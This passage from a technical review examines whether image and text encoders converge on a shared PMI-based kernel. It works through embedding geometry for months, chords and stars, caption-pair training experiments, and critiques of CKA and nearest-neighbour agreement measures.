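For the 48 contiguous US states, the theory assumes that the association between two states decays with the distance between their centres. The states are unevenly spaced, so Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues had to calculate the eigenvectors numerically. The leading eigenvectors vary slowly across the map, so neighbouring states have similar values. The team chose the decay distance by eye but reports that these patterns hardly depend on it.

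Slow waves also explain why a linear map can recover a date or a position from only a few directions in the learned space. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each faster wave improves the fit. For evenly spaced items in D dimensions, the share of the variance in position that the best linear map leaves unexplained is at most

(6/π²) / [ (r/V)^(1/D) − √D/2 ],

where r is the number of directions and V is 2 for a line and π for a flat map. The bound therefore falls as r^(−1/D). With 11 directions, it is 12 per cent for a line and 52 per cent for a flat map, which would need about 100 directions to reach 12 per cent.

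The test trained a linear map to predict the year from the word vectors of 60 randomly chosen years between 1900 and 2020. The error on those years fell at the predicted rate. The error on other years peaked at 60 directions, where the map has just enough coefficients to fit the training years exactly, but a penalty on large coefficients removed the peak. The proof assumes a sequence that wraps round, but years do not, so the test goes slightly beyond the theorem.

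### From word vectors to language models

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues calculated the word vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M* instead of training a network. They used 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 25,000 words and a window of 16 words on either side. If the counts have the symmetry, the circle follows almost automatically, so these vectors mainly test whether the counts have it.

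The simplest version of the theory assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues show that tables built from real counts have many. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that the positive and negative parts of M* each have the symmetry. The waves stay the same, but the fitted curve no longer gives their absolute size, because negative eigenvalues are treated as positive in the word vectors.

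Language models are a more independent test, because their design doesn't involve a co-occurrence table. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter model, prompts such as "The month of the year is January", "In the year 1776" and "The location of the US state New York". They recorded the vector for the last token after each of the model's 26 layers. For the states, they also used EmbeddingGemma, a text-embedding model with 308 million parameters that gives each sentence one vector of 768 numbers.

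The months formed a circle in Gemma 2 2B, the years formed an open curve, and both models had patterns that varied slowly across the map of states. The evidence is a set of plots shown beside the predictions, with no score for how well they agree.

Some structure in Gemma 2 2B's vectors comes from how the model divides text into tokens. It splits years into single digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 have similar vectors even though they are at least a century apart. The strongest pattern in its vectors for the states separated two-token names, such as "West Virginia", from the rest, and Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues left that pattern out of the comparison. Image encoders don't use text tokens, so these patterns would lower agreement between them and language models.

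#### The word "May"

In the Wikipedia vectors, "May" lies off the circle because "may" is also a common verb, so Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues left it out when they calculated the main directions. In Gemma 2 2B, "May" stayed out of place in every layer when given on its own, but moved towards its place on the circle layer by layer when it followed the words "The month of the year is".

A table of word counts has only one row for "may", so it cannot explain this change. The proofs cover only word vectors, so applying the theory to language models is an empirical generalization. The theory also doesn't specify which contexts produce the geometry.

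### Removing the months' own counts

In the most informative experiment for the PMI claim, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues removed the co-occurrence data between months that seems to produce the circle. They set the joint probability of every pair of months to its chance value, which made all 144 entries between months in M* zero. They kept every other entry in the table of 25,000 words and calculated 1,000-dimensional vectors.

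The months still formed a circle in the right order, again with "May" left out. Their similarities also came close to the original table entries, even though those entries had been set to zero.

Other words make this possible. "Ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", while "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. In the paper's model of this effect, each word i has a favourite time of year t_i, and its probability at time t is

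P(i | t) = P(i) (1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is highest at zero and averages zero over the year. If words occur independently of each other once the time of year is given, averaging over the year makes the co-occurrence ratio of any two words depend only on the difference between their favourite times. The table for all seasonal words is then circulant, and its leading eigenvalues grow in proportion to the number of such words. Deleting 144 entries changes the table by a limited amount, so with enough seasonal words the leading eigenvectors barely move.

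In the world of seasons, suppose that each season's name has nine companion words with the same PMIs as the name itself, such as "snow" and "ski" for winter. If we set the sixteen PMIs among the four names to zero and fit all forty words in two dimensions, the names still lie at the corners of a square. The dot product of a season with itself falls from 0.94 to 0.78, and its dot product with the opposite season changes from −0.94 to −0.78. With only one companion per season, these values are 0.42 and −0.42, and with no companions, both are zero.

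In a smaller test on the Wikipedia counts, ten highly seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. When Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues used more words from the 100 most seasonal, the error fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of words used. Randomly chosen words also reduced the error, but by less.

#### What the removal means for the PMI claim

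After the deletion, the PMI of any two months is zero, yet their learned similarities still follow the calendar. So at moderate dimensions, the similarity of two words can reflect how both relate to the rest of the vocabulary (second-order similarity), and need not equal their PMI.

A single encoder cannot fit the edited table exactly, however many dimensions it has. If every month has the same similarity to itself as to every other month, the squared distance between any two months is zero, so all twelve must share one vector. But then "ski" could not be closer to "December" than to "August". Adding a constant to the table does not help, because it cancels in the distance calculation.

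This counts against taking "similarity equals PMI" literally, but it makes convergence more plausible. Two media will rarely record the same pairs of events equally often, and one may lack some pairs entirely. If many other events carry the same information, encoders for the two media could still learn nearly the same kernel. That kernel would be a smoothed version of the PMI table, with unusual entries pulled towards the values predicted from the rest of the table.

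Smoothing would not correct a difference that affects the whole vocabulary. If every text about skiing came from countries where the season starts in June, "ski" and words like it would all add the same error to the kernel. The experiment changes only text, so it does not test whether images contain a similar surplus of seasonal information.

### Other symmetries

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the result from calendar shifts to any finite group of symmetries, and to continuous ones such as rotations of a sphere. A group is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. If none of them changes M*, the group determines which patterns can be eigenvectors, just as symmetry under calendar shifts determines the waves. The word counts determine how strong each pattern is and, for some groups, the exact mix of patterns.

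Storan and colleagues' musical example uses the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Transposition moves every chord up or down by the same interval, and inversion turns the intervals upside down, which exchanges major and minor. They averaged the entries of M* that these operations should make equal. This left only 19 distinct values, which explain 82 per cent of the variation in M*. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords explained nearly as much.

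The symmetry predicts that major and minor chords lie on two interleaved circles of equal radius. In the strongest plane, their order is the circle of fifths, an arrangement musicians use to show which keys are closely related. The same arrangement appeared in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained to predict hidden chords.

For the night sky, the assumption is that two stars or constellations are mentioned together at a rate that depends only on the angle between them. The eigenvectors are then spherical harmonics, the equivalent of waves on a sphere. The three that vary most slowly place the objects on a sphere. The next five vary faster, and the seven after those vary faster still.

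Berdnikov and Liokumovich had found that large language models represent 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues reanalysed their data and found the faster harmonics too, in roughly the predicted order, in five of seven models. The clear exception was GPT-OSS-120B, where the angle between two objects explained only 7 per cent of the variation in similarity, compared with 49 per cent in Mistral Large 2.

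Storan and colleagues also measured the fit, which the earlier work on months had shown only in plots. The scores below are the average cosine between each item's predicted and actual positions after the best alignment, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Items | Source of the vectors | Score | Score with shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | Counts from 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.96 | 0.35 |
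| Chords | Counts from Bach's chorales | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Chords | ChordBERT, layer 3 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| Stars and constellations | Counts from four astronomy books | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Stars and constellations | Mistral Large 2, layer 72 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

High scores for months and chords are easier to get than they look, because each prediction uses averages from the same table or network it is compared with. A high score therefore confirms the symmetry but doesn't test predictions on new data. For the months, Storan and colleagues also kept only the uses of "may" that looked like dates, which raised the score from 0.90 to 0.96. The sky is a stronger test because the predicted directions come from the objects' real positions.

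The books may score low because they contain only 131,000 words. Simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of the same kind would match the language model. However, Storan and colleagues selected these four books from 24 because their counts already correlated with positions in the sky. In the 17 million words of Wikipedia, that correlation was only 0.01, partly because many names of stars and constellations have other meanings, such as "peacock" and "mimosa".

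If general text is equally uninformative, the sphere in Mistral Large 2 probably doesn't come from the overall PMI of these names. The prompts were about closeness in the sky, which may have led the model to use what it learned from astronomical texts, much as the words "month of the year" moved "May" towards the circle. If so, comparing the model with a single PMI table for the whole training corpus could miss structure that the model has.

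## Training experiments that change the pairs or the captions

If an encoder's geometry comes from its positive pairs, changing the pairs should change how closely it matches the geometry of an encoder for another medium. Balestriero and LeCun tested this by training text encoders that differed mainly in which texts they treated as pairs. Huh and colleagues used existing networks and changed how fully the captions described each image.

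### Two captions of one photograph

Balestriero and LeCun used Flickr30k, a collection of about 30,000 photographs with five human-written captions each. They trained an image encoder on crops of the photographs and, separately, text encoders with 33 million parameters on the captions. They trained one text encoder on positive pairs made from two captions of the same photograph, and another on pairs made from a single caption. Each text in a pair was a random stretch of a caption with 15 per cent of its tokens masked. They also trained a left-to-right version of the same network to predict the next token instead.

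The table gives mutual nearest-neighbour scores on 1,000 test photographs, averaged over three runs. The last column is ρ, which is 1 if an encoding depends only on the photograph, not on how a particular caption describes it.

| Training of the text encoder | Score with the Flickr image encoder | Score with DINOv2 | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two captions of one photograph | 0.062 | 0.232 | 0.80 |
| Two maskings of one caption | 0.047 | 0.132 | 0.66 |
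| Next-token prediction, one caption | 0.042 | 0.122 | 0.61 |
| Next-token prediction, two captions in a row | 0.043 | 0.132 | – |
| Chance | 0.010 | 0.010 | – |

They also fitted a rotation between the Flickr image encoder and each text encoder on separate photographs. The nearest caption was then correct for 4.4 per cent of test photographs when the text encoder was trained on caption pairs and 2.1 per cent when it was trained by next-token prediction, compared with 0.1 per cent by chance.

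The first two rows make the fairest comparison because they use the same network, loss and captions. Two maskings of one caption share its wording, which an image encoder cannot match, while two separately written captions mostly share the scene. The values of ρ support this explanation.

The comparison with next-token prediction is less controlled. The next-token network read fewer tokens per training step and began to overfit after about 29 of its 200 passes through the data, though stopping it there raised its score with DINOv2 only from 0.122 to 0.124. Balestriero and LeCun also tuned the training settings only for caption pairs. Their two-caption control is still informative because it gave the next-token model access to the same grouping of captions. The model read two captions of the same photograph one after the other, but its scores barely rose.

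The theory does not fully explain why caption pairs work so well. If each photograph is a separate event, Li's objection to same-state pairs applies, and an ideal learner has no reason to place two beach photographs near each other. Something else must make their representations similar, such as captions that could describe several photographs or a network that gives similar texts similar vectors.

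With DINOv2, training on shortened captions matched 24.6 per cent of photographs to the right caption, compared with 18.5 per cent for whole captions. Balestriero and LeCun's explanation is that two shortened descriptions share only their common content. Shortening may also help because a fragment such as "on the beach" could come from the captions of many photographs, which would link those photographs during training.

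### Different frames of one video

Caption pairs might simply produce better text encoders, which would agree more with any good image encoder. The encoder trained on caption pairs did match human ratings of sentence similarity better than the other two. An experiment on MSR-VTT, a collection of short videos with 20 captions each, helps separate the two explanations because it varies the pairs for both the image and text encoders. Balestriero and LeCun trained image encoders on different frames of a video or crops of one frame, and text encoders on different captions or parts of one caption.

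| Image pairs | Text pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Different frames | Different captions | 0.067 |
| Crops of one frame | Different captions | 0.059 |
| Different frames | Parts of one caption | 0.043 |
| Crops of one frame | Parts of one caption | 0.039 |

All three training runs gave this order. The choice of text pairs made far more difference than the choice of image pairs. The encoders trained on crops did slightly better than those trained on frames on another measure, how often the right caption was among the five nearest after a rotation.

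DINOv2, which was itself trained on pairs of crops, agreed more with the image encoder trained on crops (0.144) than with the one trained on frames (0.132). Agreement therefore depended partly on whether the two networks had learned from similar pairs, as the theory predicts, and training on frames did not improve agreement with every network. However, the differences on the image side are small, and the encoders learned from only about 7,000 videos.

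### Web text and the image captioner

For a larger test, Balestriero and LeCun used Recap-DataComp, which has three texts for each web image. One is the alt-text, the description supplied by the web page, and the other two are "recaptions" written by LLaVA, a model that describes images. Balestriero and LeCun then measured agreement with DINOv2 on 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, the benchmark that Huh and colleagues used.

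An encoder with 109 million parameters, trained on pairs of texts about the same image, scored 0.109 after 21.6 million training samples. The same network trained on next-token prediction scored 0.111 after 900 million. The claim that caption pairs need 42 times fewer samples comes from this comparison. The ratio is uncertain because the next-token model may have reached 0.111 sooner, and Balestriero and LeCun did not score any earlier checkpoint. Measured in text tokens, the ratio is only 14, because each sample of caption pairs includes three texts.

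After 900 million samples, the encoder trained on caption pairs averaged 0.184 over three runs, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a language model with 72 billion parameters. Another run, with twice the weight on the part of the loss that keeps vectors spread out, scored 0.121. Balestriero and LeCun chose the lower weight for the later runs after seeing that result, so the benchmark influenced the setting. The average of all four runs is 0.168, still above Qwen2.5-72B, but the run with the higher weight scored well below Qwen2.5-72B and only slightly above next-token prediction on the same texts.

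The recaptions also give the text encoder visual information, although it never receives an image. LLaVA processes images with an encoder from CLIP, which was trained on matched images and texts, so LLaVA's descriptions reflect what such an encoder detects. Each pair of recaptions gives the text encoder two descriptions of the same image. Human captions contain visual information too, because their writers saw the photographs, but they don't reflect what CLIP learned.

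Experiments with the 33-million-parameter encoder show how much the source of the texts matters. The last two columns give scores with DINOv2 on the Wikipedia images.

| Texts available for each image | Positive pair | Texts of 2.24 million images | Texts of 50 million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alt-text and two recaptions | Two texts | 0.107 | 0.125 |
| Alt-text and two recaptions | Two altered copies of one text | – | 0.063 |
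| Two recaptions | Two texts | 0.080 | 0.096 |
| Two recaptions | Two altered copies of one text | – | 0.092 |
| Alt-text and a paraphrase of it | Two texts | 0.060 | – |
| Alt-text | Two altered copies of one text | 0.055 | 0.056 |

A language model wrote the paraphrases from the alt-text alone. Pairing them with the alt-text raised the score only from 0.055 to 0.060, so most of the gain on this benchmark depends on texts that a captioner wrote. The paraphrases had a clearer effect when a rotation matched Flickr photographs to captions. With paraphrase pairs, the right caption ranked first for 23.3 per cent of photographs, compared with 18.0 per cent with altered copies of the alt-text.

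Using two different recaptions as the pair, instead of two copies of one, raised the score only from 0.092 to 0.096. Two recaptions come from the same captioner and probably share its style, so they may be little better than copies at separating the scene from the wording. An alt-text and a recaption differ more in style, which could explain why mixed pairs did best. However, the encoder also benefits from seeing alt-texts, because they resemble Wikipedia captions more closely than recaptions do.

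The captioner weakens the comparison with Qwen2.5-72B, which learned from different texts. The captioner is less of a problem when two encoders learn from the same texts and only the pairs differ. The encoder trained on caption pairs scored 0.125, and the one trained on altered copies scored 0.063.

Balestriero and LeCun also varied the share of training samples that used two texts of one image. When no samples did, the score stayed between 0.054 and 0.057 as the number of images grew from 0.41 to 50.9 million. When every sample did, it rose from 0.090 to 0.115 over the same range. The score began to improve only when the share reached 30 per cent, though Flickr retrieval improved at 10 per cent. Varying the share gives stronger evidence that the pairs have an effect than a single comparison would. The preprint dates from October 2026 and appears not to have been independently replicated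 yet.

### The caption-length test

Huh and colleagues used the language model LLaMA3-8B-Instruct to summarize the detailed captions in the Densely Captioned Images dataset at several lengths. They kept the images and the trained networks the same, and averaged the mutual nearest-neighbour score over all their pairs of vision and language models. The average score rose as the captions became longer.

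Huh and colleagues interpret caption length as a measure of information. A short summary could fit many images, while a detailed caption comes closer to identifying one, so the match between images and texts becomes closer to bijective. But a language model's vector for a caption is often the average of its token vectors, and averaging over more tokens could reduce the influence of individual word choices even if the extra words added nothing about the image. They call the test preliminary, and its design can't separate the effect of added information from the effect of averaging.

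Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, repeated the test with newer models on DOCCI, a dataset with long human-written captions. They had Qwen3-8B shorten each caption to about 75, 50, 25 or 10 per cent of its length. Agreement again fell as the captions became shorter, while the ranking of model pairs stayed largely the same. Because they told Qwen3-8B to describe fewer visual details, not just to use fewer words, length and information still changed together. The shortening was also uneven. In their published example, the "10 per cent" caption has 35 words, about 20 per cent of the original's 177.

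Koepke and colleagues found that longer captions eventually stop helping. They also compared models on the 1,024 Wikipedia images by the rank correlation between their pairwise distances. As captions generated by Gemini grew longer, the correlation between vision and language models rose from 0.48 to 0.64 and then levelled off. Between two language models it was 0.92 to 0.99 at every length, so long captions do not seem to help by making individual language models less erratic. They could still help by averaging out the effects of wording, because two language models that read the same caption can agree closely even if its wording affects them both.

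#### Separating length from information

*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) averaged the vectors of several captions of the same image, which adds information without lengthening any caption. It then measured how well a linear map could predict language vectors from vision vectors. Each additional human caption improved the prediction. When Gemini paraphrases extended the pool from five captions to 15, the prediction kept improving until about ten.

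Better agreement therefore doesn't require a longer input. The gain beyond five captions also suggests that new information is not the only cause. A faithful paraphrase adds no fact about the image, but it varies the wording, so averaging can bring out what the captions have in common. Balestriero and LeCun found a similar effect with images. Averaging eight frames of a video instead of using only the middle one raised agreement with its caption from 0.148 to 0.167.

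*Time Series, Vision, and Language* (2026) replaces length with a measure of information density, the total surprisal of a caption under the language model GPT-2. The surprisal of a caption y is −log P(y), so less probable captions have higher values. Surprisal therefore distinguishes captions of the same length whose words are more or less predictable. Total surprisal still grows with length, so the paper also reports word and token counts.

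Surprisal is not the same as information about the image, however. For an image x and its caption y,

−log P(y) = PMI(x, y) − log P(y | x).

Only the PMI term measures what the caption and the image share. The other term measures how unpredictable the caption remains to someone who has seen the image, which depends partly on the writer's choice of words. An odd style or an irrelevant sentence can raise a caption's surprisal without making it describe the image any better. A cleaner test would vary the number of visual details at a fixed caption length, then add words that convey no new details.

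The caption-length test also changes only the inputs during measurement. It can show that sparse captions limit the agreement between trained networks, but not what a network would learn from sparse captions. The web experiments come closer to testing that. With altered copies as pairs, the encoder trained on recaptions scored 0.092, and the one trained on alt-texts 0.056. Recaptions also differ from alt-texts in style, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of detail.

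### Why neither experiment tests the PMI kernel

Neither set of experiments estimates the PMI of any two events, so the networks' similarities cannot be compared with PMI. Counting co-occurrences would not provide the missing values, because most photographs and captions occur only once. The training objectives also differ from those in the PMI derivation. The idealized version of Balestriero and LeCun's learner gives its strongest patterns equal weight, while the caption-length test uses many existing models, including language models whose loss does not determine the kernel.

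Another problem is that the mutual nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are closest, so a kernel can have the same neighbours as the PMI kernel but quite different values.

A direct test would need data in which an experimenter controls how often events occur together, such as generated scenes with matching captions. In the world of seasons, the experimenter could raise the joint probability of opposite seasons from 0.02 to 0.03 and lower that of a season with itself from 0.13 to 0.12, which would keep the seasons equally common. If contrastive encoders reach the PMI kernel, winter's similarity to spring should then exceed its similarity to summer by 0.51 instead of 0.92, for both photographs and words. The order of winter's neighbours would stay the same, so the mutual nearest-neighbour score might not change. An ideal whitened encoder with two dimensions would place the seasons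 at the corners of the same square before and after the change.

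## Whether existing networks agree as closely as the claim requires

Researchers can check one consequence of the PMI claim without estimating PMI. If an image encoder and a text encoder have both reached the PMI kernel of the same events, their kernels must match for every pair of items, up to a constant and a scale.

### The score that equal kernels would get

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) ignores exactly these two differences. Let K be the kernel of the image encoder and L the kernel of the text encoder:

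K(a, b) = s PMI(a, b) + C and L(a, b) = t PMI(a, b) + D,

where s and t are positive scales, such as temperatures. Centring subtracts the average of each row and column and adds back the overall average, so C and D drop out. Writing K̄ and L̄ for the centred kernels,

CKA = Σ K̄(a, b) L̄(a, b) / √( Σ K̄(a, b)² × Σ L̄(a, b)² ),

where the sums run over all pairs. K̄ is s times the centred PMI table and L̄ is t times the same table. The factor st therefore appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and the CKA is 1.

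In the world of seasons, an exact encoder with a constant of 0.213 gives winter similarities of 0.945, −0.010, −0.926 and −0.010 to winter, spring, summer and autumn. An encoder with unit vectors and a temperature of 0.1 gives 1, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.90. After centring, the second set of similarities is exactly a tenth of the first.

The same holds for any sample of items, because the kernels match pair by pair. The mutual nearest-neighbour score would also be 1 for any number of neighbours, since adding a constant to the similarities and rescaling them doesn't change their order.

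A CKA of 1 would not show that the shared kernel is the PMI kernel, and a kernel can contain errors and still have a CKA just below 1. CKA weights each pattern in a kernel by the square of its eigenvalue, so weak patterns barely affect it. A two-dimensional encoder of the seasons omits the alternating pattern but has a CKA of 0.9999 with the PMI kernel.

### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues compared language models with vision models on 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. They measured what fraction of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models shared, and reported the best match over all layers. The score was higher for language models that predicted text better, but it reached only 0.16, or an average of 1.6 shared neighbours out of ten. Unrelated models would score about 0.01.

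They had first tried CKA, which showed only "a very weak trend of alignment", even between models of the same medium. The trend became clearer when they restricted a version of CKA to close neighbours. They preferred neighbours because the exact similarity of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. Comparing neighbours is a reasonable way to test whether networks become more alike, but the PMI claim also covers the similarity of unrelated things.

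Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a real difference. Some of the gap could come from how they prepared the vectors. They rescaled each vector to length 1, which can make equal kernels unequal if the events have different PMIs with themselves and the encoders have different constants. They also capped unusually large entries, and a cap affects two rotated copies of the same vectors differently. These steps are unlikely to explain most of the gap, because pairs of models of the same medium agree much more after the same preparation.

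### Whether global agreement grows with size

If networks are approaching a common kernel, their CKA should rise as they improve. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that CKA can also rise for two reasons unrelated to convergence. Wider networks get higher scores by chance when the sample is small. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers to compare, so the highest score among those pairs is more likely to be high by chance.

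The effect of width can be large. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA after randomly re-pairing m images and captions as

√(d₁ d₂) / (m − 1),

where d₁ and d₂ are effective dimensions, which measure how many directions each set of vectors really uses. With 1,024 pairs, two networks with effective dimensions of 100 would score 0.10 by chance, and two with 400 would score 0.39. A high CKA on a small sample is therefore weak evidence that two kernels are equal.

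Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times and recording the score of the best layer match each time. They set a threshold that only 5 per cent of these shuffled scores exceed, then rescaled the real score so that the threshold became 0 and a perfect match stayed at 1. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models on the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. The correlation between linear CKA and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39 for Procrustes distance, which compares two sets of vectors after the best rotation, but stayed near 0.85 for the neighbour score.

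They conclude that networks converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall geometry. Even among close items, a version of CKA sensitive only to short distances showed no agreement after correction. They describe this as refining the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it. Agreement on neighbours without agreement on distances is a more serious problem for the PMI claim, because equal kernels require equal distances, up to scale.

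Shi and colleagues reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the highest chance score, which need not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a large one scores 0.35 with a threshold of 0.20. The larger model has the higher raw score, but its corrected score is lower, at 0.19 compared with 0.22.

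They tested this on four families of language models. The table gives the rank correlation between model size and CKA, averaged over vision models.

| Language models | Best layers, uncorrected | Best layers, corrected |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues chose the layer in advance, either halfway through the network or at the end, correction did not change the sign of the trend in any family. They therefore consider global convergence an open question. The correction is still a valid test of whether two networks are related, but it is a poor way to compare networks of different sizes.

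The trend also depends on how the vectors are prepared. Halfway through the layers of the BLOOMZ models, the correlation between size and CKA was 0.70 with both of Huh and colleagues' preparation steps, capping large entries and rescaling the vectors, but −1.00 when Shi and colleagues only rescaled them. The correlation between size and the neighbour score also reversed, from 0.84 to −0.92. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. These results don't establish whether kernels are converging.

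### Closer neighbours in larger collections

Among 1,024 varied images, an item's ten nearest neighbours may be only loosely related to it. Koepke and colleagues added more candidates, up to one million items from Wikipedia and 15 million from the web collection LAION. The agreement score for one vision model and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with ten neighbours, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with one neighbour. Pairs of models from the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections, so models can still agree when there are many candidates.

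The score stayed stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1 per cent of the collection. Among a million items, the advantage of stronger language models disappeared with ten neighbours and returned with 10,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and text models share broad categories but arrange the items within them differently.

Shi and colleagues found a similar fall in scores on COCO photographs, from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. They attribute at least part of it to the change of scale, since ten neighbours cover a shorter distance in a larger collection. The change of scale explains why the two studies' scores differ, but it doesn't make the models' kernels any closer to equal, because equal kernels would agree at every scale.

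Koepke and colleagues also asked whether newer language models are closing the gap. They tested 55 models and checked whether the original study's trend held for those that beat its strongest model on at least one benchmark. When they measured ability with four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the trend predicted these newer models' agreement with DINOv2 less accurately than assigning every model the group's average agreement. The trend partly held when they measured ability by text prediction or by HellaSwag, a commonsense test. They kept the vision models fixed, so better ones might still raise agreement.

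A further test on ImageNet photographs, with generated captions of up to 500 words, compared all pairs of items instead of only neighbours. CKA between vision and language models was 83 to 92 per cent of its value between two vision models, but the rank correlation between distances was only 51 to 58 per cent of its value between two vision models. The CKA figure is higher because a few strong patterns dominate it. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three strongest patterns in each representation, which carried 80 per cent of the CKA weight, the rank correlation was 0.75. Adding the weaker patterns lowered it to 0.55. Models of the same medium agreed on the weaker patterns, so these were not just noise.

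### Neighbours without matching distances

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that comparing neighbour scores with CKA changes two things at once. Neighbour scores are local and ignore exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances, the number of links shared by two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree connects all the items with the shortest possible total length of links.

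Across the same kind of 204 model pairs, both tree overlap and neighbour overlap rose with model size after correction, and the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.968. They then gave each shared link a weight of

e^(−|log d₁ − log d₂| / τ),

where d₁ and d₂ are its lengths in the two models, after removing differences in overall scale, and τ is the tolerance. Equal kernels would give every link a weight of 1 at any tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.01, a 1 per cent difference in length reduces the weight to 0.37, and a 5 per cent difference reduces it to less than 0.01.

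| Tolerance τ | Neighbour overlap kept | Tree overlap kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The figures for a tolerance of 1 imply that the distances between shared neighbours differ by roughly 15 per cent or more on average. Any imperfect match will lose some agreement at strict tolerances. More telling is that agreement also rose less steeply with model size as the tolerance became stricter, both for neighbours and for trees. Agreement about which items belong together increased with model size much more than agreement about how far apart they are.

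The tree result adds less about global structure than it seems to. Shi and colleagues prove that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. They found that these links made up about 88 per cent of those shared by the vision and language trees. The remaining links agreed more than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but this agreement showed no clear trend with size.

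### Why low agreement does not refute the theorem

The theorem states that learners have equal kernels if they and their world meet certain conditions. Unequal kernels show only that at least one condition fails, and several obviously fail in these studies. None of the 204 pairs contains two learners that the theorem covers. Every language model learned to predict the next token, an objective that does not determine the kernel between texts. Most of the vision models learned to classify images, fill in hidden patches or match crops. CLIP used a contrastive loss, but with separate encoders for images and captions. The captions also omit much of what the images show.

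Different objectives could lower CKA even if two networks had learned the same relations. Shi and colleagues proved this for InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, whose best scores follow the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio and the ratio itself. In their idealized world, a squared distance D under InfoNCE becomes

2(1 − e^(−D/2t))

under the spectral loss, where t is the temperature. The order of all distances is the same, so the neighbours match perfectly, but the CKA stays below 1.

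This doesn't explain the gap in existing networks, however, because they disagree about which pairs are farther apart, not just about how to scale the distances. Shi and colleagues fitted a straight line between the squared distances in vision and language models, then allowed any rising curve, which typically accounted for only another 0.04 to 0.12 per cent of the discrepancy. Koepke and colleagues' rank correlations are also below 1, whereas they would equal 1 if the networks differed only by a rising curve.

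Limited data may contribute to any disagreement between existing networks. In simulations of the idealized world, Shi and colleagues checked whether the two contrastive learners ranked all the distances among eight items in the same order. None of 96 pairs did so with up to about 270 million training examples, while 94 did with 17 billion. Exact order is a strict standard, but these were ideal learners in a small world that met the theorem's assumptions.

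The measurements are therefore evidence against the claim that existing image and text networks share one kernel, whether PMI or any other. They do not show what contrastive learners would learn from closely matched data.

### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies compared an existing network's kernel with PMIs counted in its own training data. Huh and colleagues did estimate PMIs between pixel colours, but they compared them with language models' layouts of colour words, not with the kernel of a network trained on those images. A direct test would estimate PMIs from how often chosen items occur together in a network's training data, then compare them with the network's kernel. The items would have to recur often, such as common objects that appear both in video frames and by name in text. Even these would require a very large collection. If two objects each account for one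 observation in 10,000, they would be expected to occur together by chance only ten times in a billion pairs.

The objects should also be narrowly defined. If "dog" covers many breeds, the dot product of two averaged vectors gives an average of PMIs, which is generally lower than the PMI calculated from the combined counts.

For contrastive encoders trained with the same window used for the counts, similarity plotted against PMI should form a straight line. The line should also hold for strongly associated pairs, which are a better test because weakly associated pairs hardly distinguish PMI from M*, the table that a simplified word2vec learns. Comparing PMI tables computed from two halves of the data would show how much disagreement comes from counting error alone.

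The test should also compare the PMI table for images with the one for text, because even perfect encoders agree only if the two tables match. If the tables match but the kernels do not, the cause must be the networks or their training.
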